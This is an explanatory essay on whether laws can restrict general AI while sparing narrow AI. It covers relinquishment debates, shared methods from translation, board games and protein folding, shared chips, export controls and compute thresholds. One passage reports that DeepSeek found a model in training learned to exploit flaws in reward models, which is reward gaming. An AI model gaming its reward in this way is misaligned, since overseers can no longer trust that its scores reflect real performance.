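# Why narrow and general AI are hard to separate, and what this means for targeted regulation

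## Narrow AI, general AI and the claim that they cannot be separated

Narrow AI means a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as transcribing speech. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can perform, or readily learn, most human cognitive tasks. Much of the argument over how to regulate AI is about whether a law can treat the two differently. Medicine, science and industry already rely on narrow systems, while the gravest warnings, including those of human extinction, concern general ones. Many people therefore want governments to restrict general AI and leave narrow AI alone, and several current proposals for a ban would do this.

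Targeted regulation is meant to restrict one class of AI and spare the rest. An old objection is that no government could do this cleanly, because narrow and general AI draw on the same methods, chips, researchers and money, so a restriction on one also falls on the other. If the objection is right, targeted regulation will either deprive society of useful tools or fail to stop the AI it targets. But people who make the objection often mean different things by it, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

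### Generality, capability and autonomy

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It cannot translate a sentence or play draughts, and further use would not teach it to. Sotala and Yampolskiy write in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, that moving a narrow system to a new task often takes "major modifications or even a complete redesign". A clear case of general AI would be a single system that could keep a firm's books, then learn to draft the firm's contracts from the materials a new employee gets, then learn a job that did not exist when engineers built the system. People disagree about whether any existing machine comes close enough to be called general AI.

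Generality is a matter of degree. A program that plays only chess is narrower than one that can learn any board game, and both are far narrower than a program that writes code, summarises contracts and solves physics problems. Sotala and Yampolskiy divide AI into two classes, but they explain in a footnote that they do this for simplicity and do not assume the real difference is so clear-cut.

Generality is easy to confuse with capability, which is how well a system performs its tasks. A chess engine on a phone beats the world champion but can do nothing else, so it is superhuman and narrow. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) could therefore call all existing AIs "infrahuman when judged in terms of flexible, general intelligence", years after computers had beaten the best human chess players.

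Autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person approving each step, is also distinct from generality. Trading algorithms are narrow but autonomous, because they buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to check. Sotala and Yampolskiy recount that rapid automated trading contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Their survey also discusses a hypothetical "Oracle AI" that has general intelligence but only answers questions. A law based on superhuman performance would cover the chess engine, while one based on autonomy would cover the trading algorithms and might miss the oracle.

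Suppose a software firm sells a chatbot only for customer service, and it answers questions about refunds and late parcels and declines everything else. If it works by matching questions to a script, it is narrow by any standard. But the firm might instead have built it from a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text, and added a page of instructions telling it to answer only those questions. The underlying model could still do thousands of other jobs, and anyone who deleted the instructions or persuaded the chatbot to ignore them could put it to other uses. Whether this chatbot counts as narrow depends on whether one looks at the seller's stated purpose, the product's behaviour or what the underlying model can do.

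### Spillover, collateral and leakage

Three claims tend to travel together in this debate.

- The spillover claim: restricting narrow AI, or the inputs it uses, would also slow research on general AI.
- The collateral claim: restricting general AI would also restrict useful narrow AI.
- The leakage claim: if a law leaves narrow AI free, progress in narrow AI will advance general AI despite a ban on the latter.

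Imagine a hospital that uses two programs. One flags fractures on X-rays, using a small network that its makers trained from scratch on X-ray images alone. The other drafts discharge letters, using a large language model that the hospital rents from an outside company. Parliament then bans general AI, defined broadly enough to include the language model. The ban stops the letter-writing program but not the X-ray program, so the collateral claim is true only of the first. Now suppose the X-ray team publishes a cheaper way to train any kind of network, and a laboratory abroad uses it to build a general system. Leakage has then happened through the program that suffered no collateral harm. The makers of the letter-writing program only wrote instructions for another company's model, so their work produced nothing that could leak.

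Spillover and leakage assume different conditions, though they can look like the same claim. Spillover concerns what happens while general AI research is still legal. The big laboratories then have thousands of researchers of their own, so closing down the X-ray team would hardly slow them. Leakage concerns what happens after those laboratories have had to stop, when the X-ray team's paper may be one of the few things still moving the field forward. Spillover can also occur without leakage. For example, a heavy tax on AI chips would slow everyone who trains large networks, even if no idea ever passed from one team to another.

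The claims also support different policies. If true, the collateral claim is a reason to ban less, while the leakage claim is a reason to ban more or to give up on bans altogether.

### The early arguments

The objection grew out of a debate about relinquishment, the deliberate abandonment of a line of technology. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy suggested in a magazine article that humanity might have to give up at least some research on AGI, nanotechnology and genetics. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the inventor Ray Kurzweil opposed anything so broad but supported "fine-grained relinquishment", under which governments ban some dangerous aspects of a technology and let general work on it proceed. People who now propose banning only general AI are asking for roughly the same thing. James Hughes, whose views they also survey, denied that AGI research has any clear dividing line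 between the safe and the dangerous. He thought biological weapons were a poor precedent, because the countries that gave them up did not give up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, and should not have. Supporters of a targeted ban can also use that example, because it shows that countries can ban weapons and still leave vaccine research free.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), who were trying to build AGI through the open-source project OpenCog, made a fuller argument in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that governments were very unlikely to ban such work. They expected that after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AI is near, some nations would continue development for the benefits while diplomats were still negotiating. Before then, a ban would have to restrict products already in everyday use.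 They found it hard to imagine the US government forcing search engines back to the standard of 1997 because better language processing is a step toward AGI. They also asked who would stop a hedge-fund programmer from quietly replacing a government-approved linear regression with better machine learning.

Goertzel and Pitt anticipated the objection that these are all narrow systems and a ban would target something else. They granted that narrow AI and AGI are clearly different concepts, but they could not supply a rigorous test for telling a narrow system from a "proto-AGI", one that represents dramatic partial progress toward human-level AI. They asked at precisely what level of intelligence a government would ban a conversational search interface, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. They also asked how anyone would distinguish, across all areas of application, a competent and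 harmless narrow system from one with enough general intelligence to count as a step toward dangerous AGI.

Their main evidence was a workshop where a dozen AGI experts had met largely to devise such tests and had come to no definitive conclusions. The experts recommended a looser approach, in which evaluators run several rigorous tests in different scenarios and use judgement to combine the results. An earlier workshop on a similar theme had settled even less. OpenCog was further evidence, since its developers aimed at AGI but its learning modules also worked as narrow AI.

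The workshop was one meeting of a dozen people who were trying to measure partial progress toward something nobody had built. Their failure to agree on a single test does not show that a regulator could not draw a usable line. Courts decide whether a driver was careless without any formula, and an expert agency could make a combined judgement over many tests. The failure does count against a rule precise enough for a programmer to check her own work against it. Goertzel and Pitt were also asking about precursors to general AI. It would be easier to identify a system that had already shown broad competence, but a law that waited until then might come too late.

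Their own conclusion rests mostly on the collateral claim. They argue that narrow AI is valuable, nearly always harmless and closely integrated into the economy, so a ban that could not avoid it would never pass. They contrast this with nuclear power, which governments did slow down. Nuclear technology was confined to one sector, and everyone knew what the restriction covered.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought that experts could distinguish narrow from general AI research case by case. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) proposed boards like those that review medical research. A team of AI experts would read each proposal and decide whether it concerned a limited-domain system or might lead to a full AGI. Projects that might lead to uncontrolled AGI would lose access to funding or face partial or complete bans,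 with a possible exception for work on safety and control. He gave programs that sort mail or check spelling as examples of research that is certainly ethical.

A board of this kind needs no formula, but it would have to predict, before any system exists, whether the planned work "may potentially lead" to AGI. A cautious board could apply those words to most of machine learning, and a relaxed one to almost none of it. Spelling is also a weaker example than it was, because some writing tools now correct text with large language models. Six years after Yampolskiy's chapter, the many calls for AI review boards, including one by Yampolskiy and Fox, had still not addressed how to design one in practice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019).

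Yampolskiy himself doubted that the world could relinquish AGI. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, he said it was conceivable, since the Amish and North Korea are unlikely to build superintelligent machines soon, but he called forcing similar restrictions on everyone "neither practical nor desirable". He noted that hardware kept getting cheaper and said he would not have been surprised if the first AI came out of somebody's garage. Even a perfect test for AGI would not solve this enforcement problem, because a government cannot test a system it has not found. The worry looks weaker now than it did then, however, since the most general systems so far have come from companies with very large computing budgets.

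Two years after the review-board chapter, Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation but rejected relinquishment. They repeated Goertzel and Pitt's point that no clear division exists between narrow and general AI and that attempts to establish one had failed, but they treated this as a difficulty with regulation rather than a reason to abandon it. They expected that rules on particular applications, such as high-frequency trading, would probably not turn into rules on basic AGI research. They also worried about lobbying, secret projects and the need for nearly every country to take part. Even so, they were "generally supportive of regulation", because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes and because states had managed to regulate many other technologies internationally. They left open which approach would work best. They rejected relinquishment as not viable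 because no society had ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology comparable to AGI.

Their survey also contains a version of the leakage claim that does not depend on techniques transferring from narrow to general AI. As narrow systems automate more tasks, the remaining tasks, which require an adaptability narrow AI lacks, make up a growing share of the economy. The reward for building AGI therefore grows, and a ban would face rising commercial pressure.

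In Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, a chapter of his book *The Singularity Principles*, the futurist David Wood considered it credible that the world might agree not to create AGI if someone made a compelling enough argument. Governments might then permit limited work on AI and block any development that could let AGI emerge, but Wood thought it would be hard to tell which developments to block. He cited a 2021 paper in which four DeepMind researchers hypothesised that learning by trial and error to maximise a reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. Wood called this a minority view but thought it rash to rule out. If it is correct, a ban would have to stop people from scaling up existing systems, and nobody can be sure which modifications would raise a system's effective scale enough to produce AGI. He saw the same problem in almost every project to improve today's AI,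 and thought it extremely unlikely that they could all be halted. He proposed instead that regulators require developers to match their effort on capability with effort on safety.

In *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (2023), a post on his blog dw2, Wood suggested that an everyday improvement, such as better fact-checking or emotion recognition, might push a collection of AI modules over the threshold.

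This argument depends on our not knowing where the threshold lies. Even if any improvement might bring AGI closer, not all improvements are necessarily equally likely to do so. A regulator who thinks a much larger language model is far riskier than a better fact-checker can act on that ranking without knowing where the threshold is. The ranking could be wrong, and Wood is right that researchers disagree about which path leads to AGI.

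### The premises

The objection in its strongest form needs four premises, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. Shared methods: the techniques that improve narrow systems also improve general ones. The leakage claim depends mainly on this.
2. Shared hardware: developers train both on the same chips. dw2 makes the point about large farms of graphics processors, which serve to train many types of AI. If that is so, a limit on chips slows narrow and general work together.
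3. Shared people and funding: the same researchers move between narrow and general projects, and the revenue from one pays for the other.
4. No stable boundary between finished systems: even with a complete product in front of them, inspectors could not reliably say whether it is narrow or general, or a small modification could turn a narrow product into a general one.

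## Shared methods

Some techniques from narrow AI have improved general systems. For example, the design used in today's large language models first appeared in a paper on machine translation. It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because "technique" covers several things, some of which engineers reuse far more readily than others.

### What a training method contains

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who trains one has to choose four things. The architecture specifies which numbers the calculation combines and in what order. The objective is a formula that scores how wrong the network's output is. The optimiser is the procedure that changes the parameters, a little at a time, to lower that score. The data are the examples the network is trained on.

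The hospital's X-ray program learned from X-rays that radiologists had labelled, and its objective penalised it for missing a fracture or reporting one that wasn't there. A team that wanted a language model would need text instead, and an objective that scores guesses about the next word. It could keep the optimiser, which works the same way for any kind of data. Whether it could keep the architecture would depend on the design, since some architectures suit only one kind of data and others suit almost any.

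A training method is knowledge, and no government can take it back once someone has published it. A trained model is a file of numbers that somebody holds, and one method can produce many models. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The same algorithm was used for all three games, but a separate network was trained for each. The method was therefore general, at least across board games, while each network could play only its own game.

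In practice this distinction is less clear. Companies keep some methods secret, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they see signs of the industry moving away from open sharing. Some developers also put a model's weights online, which makes the model about as hard to recall as an idea. But a law can at least name a model and forbid people to train, sell or run it.

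### From translation to general language models

Until 2017 the leading translation systems mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Each step depends on the one before, so engineers could not spread the work on a sentence across many processors. Many of these systems also had a component called attention, which lets the network focus on selected parts of the source sentence as it translates. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, found that one form of attention added 5 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

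*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has no recurrent part and relies on attention to connect the words.

Suppose the network has to translate "She put the lamp on the table and switched it on" into German, where the word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it stands for. The network needs to connect "it" with "lamp" and not with "table". For every word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "it" with the key of each word in the sentence, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values using those weights. If training has gone well, "lamp" gets a large weight and "table" a small one. For all the words at once, the calculation is

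$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, softmax is the function that produces the weights, and $d_k$ is the length of each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the comparisons from growing so large that learning stalls. Nothing in the formula refers to language. The rows could stand for words, patches of a photograph or amino acids.

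Vaswani and colleagues trained their English-German system on about 4.5 million sentence pairs, which took three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard test, more than 2 points above the best earlier result. They also tried the transformer on a different task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, and with little tuning it came close to the best specialised programs. They published their code. A year later, virtually every system in the news task of WMT, a yearly translation competition, used a transformer, according to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019).

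General language models kept the attention calculation, the stack of many similar layers and the method of producing text one piece at a time. The training objective barely changed. The translator learned to predict the next piece of a German sentence from the English original and the German so far, and a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from whatever came before. Most developers dropped the half of the network that processed the original sentence. They had to add pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a broad body of data. This required far more text and computing power than Vaswani and colleagues had used.

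Recent general models still use methods from earlier translation systems. *Bridging Technology and Humanities* (2025) traces both OpenAI's o1-preview and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to the transformer. R1 also uses a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The transformer paper reports that its model translated better than an earlier mixture-of-experts system, so R1 combines two ideas that once competed on the same translation test.

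"Attention Is All You Need" is the best historical case for the leakage claim. The work was cheap and its stated purpose was translation. If Yampolskiy's proposed review board had been asked in early 2017 whether the work might lead to AGI, it would have had little reason to stop it, though the paper does mention plans to extend the design to images, audio and video. The paper is weaker evidence for the spillover claim. Other teams were also trying to get rid of slow step-by-step reading, and the paper compares its design with two of their systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S. If a government had shut down this one project, someone else might well have found a similar design a little later.

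### From board games to reasoning models

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to get a reward. Board games suit it because a program can play millions of games quickly and the rules determine who won. In the 1960s, Arthur Samuel was already writing about a program that learned to play checkers.

AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and puts out two things: a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$, where $+1$ is a win, $0$ a draw and $-1$ a loss. Before each move the program explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. This search produces a second, usually better, set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays both sides of a game in this way and records the actual result, $z$. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$,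 to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the forecast. The second falls as the network's move probabilities come closer to those from the search, and the third penalizes very large parameters. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better move probabilities to imitate.

AlphaZero was given only the rules and started from random play. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, although generating the training games alone took 5,000 specialised processors. It lost none of the 100 games in a later match.

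An earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, had played only Go, and Silver and colleagues made it more general largely by removing features specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. This isn't true of chess, where pawns move only forward, so they removed that feature. They also replaced the estimate of the chance of winning with an estimate of the expected result, because chess has draws. They still had to encode the board and the legal moves for each game, and they scaled one setting to the typical number of legal moves. The other settings were the same across games.

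Seven years later DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning. Its paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a first version called R1-Zero, which began as a pretrained model. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program checked whether the final answer was right or whether the code passed its tests, and gave a further reward for laying out the answer in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

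$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each scores 1 while the others score 0, the adjusted scores are about $+1.7$ for the right answers and $-0.6$ for the wrong ones. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones and less likely to produce answers like the wrong ones. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training stage, which used no human-written examples of reasoning.

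R1-Zero, like AlphaZero, learned through repeated attempts, automatic scoring and adjustment, and discovered good strategies without human demonstrations. Its training sampled complete answers instead of using search, and it had no opponent. It also started from a base model that already got some answers right, not from random behaviour. Without such a model, there would have been little to reward.

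DeepSeek also had to do much more work to turn R1-Zero into a useful general model. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read and did poorly at tasks such as open-ended writing. The company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then did a round of ordinary training on about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). No simple rule can score how helpful a reply is, so DeepSeek trained a separate model to do it, using 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The company had avoided such models for reasoning tasks because it found that the model being trained learned to exploit their flaws.

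Reinforcement learning links narrow and general AI less directly than the transformer does. *DeepSeek-R1* presents its algorithm as a simplification of proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017 that developers already used widely on language models. The algorithm does not include AlphaZero's most distinctive feature, search guided by a network. Work on board games may have encouraged developers as much as it gave them methods. It showed that a network could learn by trial and error to surpass the best human-designed programs wherever its attempts could be scored reliably, as they often can be in mathematics and programming.

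### From language and images to proteins

AlphaFold took ideas in the other direction. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the first version, from 2018, predicted the distances between amino acids with a convolutional network, a design familiar from image recognition. The second version, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), used attention, which other researchers had already tried on proteins because of its success with language.

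AlphaFold 2's developers borrowed a training objective from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. AlphaFold 2 receives a protein's sequence lined up with similar sequences from other organisms. During training, the team hid or altered some of the amino acids in these sequences, and the network had to restore them. The team also borrowed a method similar to one used in image recognition. A trained network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the team used its more confident predictions as extra training data for a new network.

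A good deal was new, however. The main block of the network, the Evoformer, keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of amino acids. *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2* calls it a derivative of the transformer. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart, so the Evoformer updates each pair's entry using the entries that link both amino acids to a third. A later stage uses a form of attention that gives the same result however the molecule is rotated. The team also designed an objective that compares predicted and true atom positions from many viewpoints, and it relied on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had determined experimentally over decades.

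In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues removed its components one at a time and found that many of them contributed to the accuracy. Training a standard transformer on protein sequences would not have produced AlphaFold 2.

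AlphaFold 3 needed less special-purpose machinery. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the stage that produces the final structure with "a relatively standard diffusion approach". Diffusion is well known from image generators. Engineers add random noise to training images and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture. AlphaFold 3 does the same with the coordinates of atoms. The network that removes the noise is a transformer, as *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* notes.

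Abramson and colleagues dropped the special treatment of rotation and most of the rules about chemical bonds after finding that simplifying the corresponding part of AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only slightly. The new version, AlphaFold 3, handles DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules as well as proteins. Like other generative models, it produced plausible but false output, in this case structure in regions of a protein that have none. To counter this, the team also trained it on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model, which showed such regions as long loose loops. They also had to devise a new way to estimate the model's confidence, and they kept a simpler block that still works on pairs of amino acids.

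So the shared portion of the method grew between 2018 and 2024, which supports the premise. But the leakage claim depends on ideas moving from narrow systems to general ones, and here they moved into a narrow system. The parts that the AlphaFold teams invented mostly concern the geometry of molecules and seem to have little use in a chatbot. A protein laboratory that published only improvements of that kind would contribute very little to general AI, though it could contribute a lot if it published a better optimiser or a form of attention that needs less compute.

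This history also suggests a mild version of the collateral claim. If general AI research stopped, existing narrow tools would keep working, but biologists would lose one source of new ideas. They could still use everything already published, and some of the ideas they borrowed came from image recognition and image generation, which are fairly narrow fields.

### Narrow systems with other methods

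Plenty of software that people call AI shares almost nothing with a large language model. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 applications used to make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a child is at risk of maltreatment or how likely a customer is to make an insurance claim. They report in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most of these tools used decades-old statistical techniques, chiefly regression, with a small set of hand-picked factors. Regression fits a formula that adds up the factors, each with its own weight. More complex machine learning was rare, and none of the tools used transformers.

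They think safety is a major reason, because a complicated model's failures are hard to foresee. Their example is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

The list covers predictions about individuals and leaves out most of science and industry. It also describes practice at one point in time, and the organisations using these tools could switch to newer methods, much as Goertzel and Pitt imagined a hedge-fund programmer quietly replacing an approved regression. Still, the list shows that a restriction on frontier methods would not disable automated decision-making in general, since these tools would keep working.

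In business forecasting, developers have similarly built large pretrained models to predict series such as sales, borrowing the architecture and training approach of language models. A practitioner's blog post, *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, says these models struggle to beat statistical models half a century old. This is one person's experience in a fast-moving area, so it is weak evidence.

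The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero defeated is a purer example of a narrow system built with separate methods. It scored a position by adding up features that chess experts had designed, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight. It searched about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. It played far better than any human without using a neural network. But it lost to AlphaZero, and Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020. Using a separate method can keep a narrow system outside rules on general AI but also make it weaker than its competitors.

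The counterexamples show that the premise isn't true of all narrow AI. They do less to reassure people who want to protect the most impressive narrow systems, because translation software and AlphaFold do share methods with general models.

### Rules on methods and rules on models

A law against the methods would do all the damage that critics of targeted regulation predict. If a government banned transformers, it would ban AlphaFold as well as chatbots. It would also be trying to suppress a one-line formula and code that anyone could download in 2017.

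A law against training or running certain models targets those models rather than the methods they share with others. AlphaFold 3 and DeepSeek-R1 both contain transformers, but they are separate files from separate training runs on different data, and only R1 can draft a contract. Deleting R1 would not affect AlphaFold 3. An argument that such a law must also restrict narrow AI therefore needs more than shared methods to support it, perhaps something about chips or the difficulty of telling the models apart.

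Shared methods make leakage through published research plausible. The transformer shows that it has happened at least once, with very large effects. It is unclear how often to expect it, because histories of AI record the ideas that spread and leave out the thousands that didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They suggest that this may be happening in AI, where the transformer has been dominant for most of a decade. If so, the great majority of papers on narrow AI would do nothing for general AI. But if a ban had to last for decades, there would still be many chances for a paper to be an exception.

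A published idea is only part of what it takes to build a general model. Someone still has to gather the data and train the model, and a law can forbid that step without restricting the idea. Better methods make the step cheaper, so their leakage might gradually weaken such a law.

Distinguishing methods from models does not protect a narrow product that runs on a general model, such as the hospital's letter-writing program.

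## Shared chips, and training compute as a dividing line

Anyone who trains a large model has to buy or rent thousands of chips. A government can count chips, tax them or keep them out of a country, which it cannot do with a published formula, so hardware looks like a good place to enforce a rule on general AI. However, the same chips also train narrow AI.

### Why one chip can train so many models

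Most of the work in training a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which a computer multiplies rows of numbers by columns of numbers and adds up the results. The attention formula contains two such multiplications, and the layers around it do many more. The individual sums don't depend on each other, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. Engineers call these chips accelerators. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), and Google makes its own, called TPUs.

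The numbers can represent almost anything. A shop's recommendation system represents each customer and each product as a list of numbers, and its network multiplies them to predict what the customer will buy. A weather model starts from the wind, temperature and humidity at points around the globe and predicts their values a few hours later. Both systems use different data and networks from a language model, but they do the same arithmetic.

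Developers of narrow systems use the leading chips. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) trained a weather model on 32 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, and report in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* that Google DeepMind trained its own weather model, GraphCast, on 32 TPUs for about four weeks. According to NVIDIA, the biotechnology start-up EvolutionaryScale used the newer H100 for ESM3, a model of proteins. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on what cloud companies could do for regulators, notes that AI accelerators sometimes run non-AI work as well, namely graphics and scientific computing.

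### Export controls and the Sanders bill

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that the controls define restricted chips by performance. The 2022 rules covered the A100, so a Chinese weather laboratory that wanted 32 A100s faced the same restriction as a company building a chatbot. Ansari adds that the controls give officials no way to check what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, which would make an exemption for weather forecasting hard to police.

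Controls on the fastest chips affect everyone who wants them, but they do the most damage to the largest training runs. Subramanian and colleagues needed their 32 chips for about six hours. Chips a tenth as fast could do the same job in two and a half days, if they had enough memory. A company that needs thousands of the best chips for months could not switch to slower ones as easily.

Limiting data centres is a blunter approach. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. A site would count as one if it was used to develop or operate "artificial intelligence models at scale", or if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had either liquid cooling or server racks that could each receive at least 20 kilowatts.

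The bill has no exemption for narrow AI, medicine or science, and it leaves "at scale" undefined. The test based on power and cooling doesn't mention AI. The moratorium would therefore block a national weather service from building a new 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer for conventional physics simulations, even if the machine never trained a neural network.

The bill's aims partly explain this breadth. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect jobs, share the industry's wealth, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. A data centre running recommendation systems uses as much electricity as one of the same size running chatbots, so the difference between narrow and general AI doesn't matter to someone worried about electricity bills. But if the main goal is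 to stop superintelligence, the bill covers a lot that is unrelated to it.

Existing data centres could keep running, so most narrow tools now in use would go on working. Small projects would also have somewhere to train, since thirty-two A100s draw about 13 kilowatts at full load, less than a thousandth of 20 megawatts. The main cost to the owners of these tools and projects would probably come later, as competition for a fixed amount of data-centre space raised the price of renting chips.

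The bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips and computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to a summary called *Section by Section*. The text of the Senate bill limits the ban to hardware meant for an AI data centre or for training or running AI models at scale. But it covers computers, networking equipment and data storage as well as chips, and it would give no special treatment to a foreign hospital network or weather service that used AI at scale.

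### Counting the operations

Defenders of targeted regulation can reasonably reply that narrow and general AI may use the same chips, but they use very different quantities of them, and a law can regulate the quantity.

The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. One such operation, an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP. For a transformer, a rule of thumb gives the total:

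$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word or one amino acid in a protein. For each token, running the network takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training, puts the true multiplier between 5 and 8 in most cases and uses 6. The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens represent, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to models of chemistry.

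Take a specialised model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training data. Its training compute is

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (1 \times 10^{12}) = 1.8 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

A general model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

The general model needs 2,000 times as much compute, because it has about 133 times as many parameters and 15 times as much data. Subramanian and colleagues' 32 chips performed about $10^{19}$ operations an hour. At that rate, the specialised model would take 75 days to train and the general one about 410 years, so a university could train the specialised model, but a general model of that size needs a data centre.

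### Narrow and frontier models compared

Real models show a similar gap, though many of the published figures are estimates. Developers often don't report training compute, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI, often has to estimate it, according to its documentation.

Weather models are at the low end of training compute. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that GraphCast took about $10^{21}$ FLOP to train, and their own model matched its accuracy with $6 \times 10^{19}$. Weather models are also small. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) lists four leading ones, from GraphCast with 37 million parameters to Aurora with 1.3 billion.

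Protein models can be much larger. AlphaFold 2 took fewer than $10^{23}$ FLOP, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The largest model in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* is xTrimoPGLM-100B. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained it on 768 A100s for more than five months. It has 100 billion parameters and learned from 1 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which matches Epoch's figure. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, training ESM3 took over $10^{24}$ FLOP, which its developers believed was the most compute that had been used on a biological model.

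The first general model in Epoch AI's data to pass $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

| Model | Purpose | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues' model | Weather | $6 \times 10^{19}$ | Subramanian and colleagues |
| GraphCast | Weather | about $10^{21}$ | Subramanian and colleagues |
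| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structure | below $10^{23}$ | *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | about $6 \times 10^{23}$ | Epoch AI |
| ESM3 | Proteins | over $10^{24}$ | Biohub |
| Grok-3 | General | over $10^{26}$ | Epoch AI |

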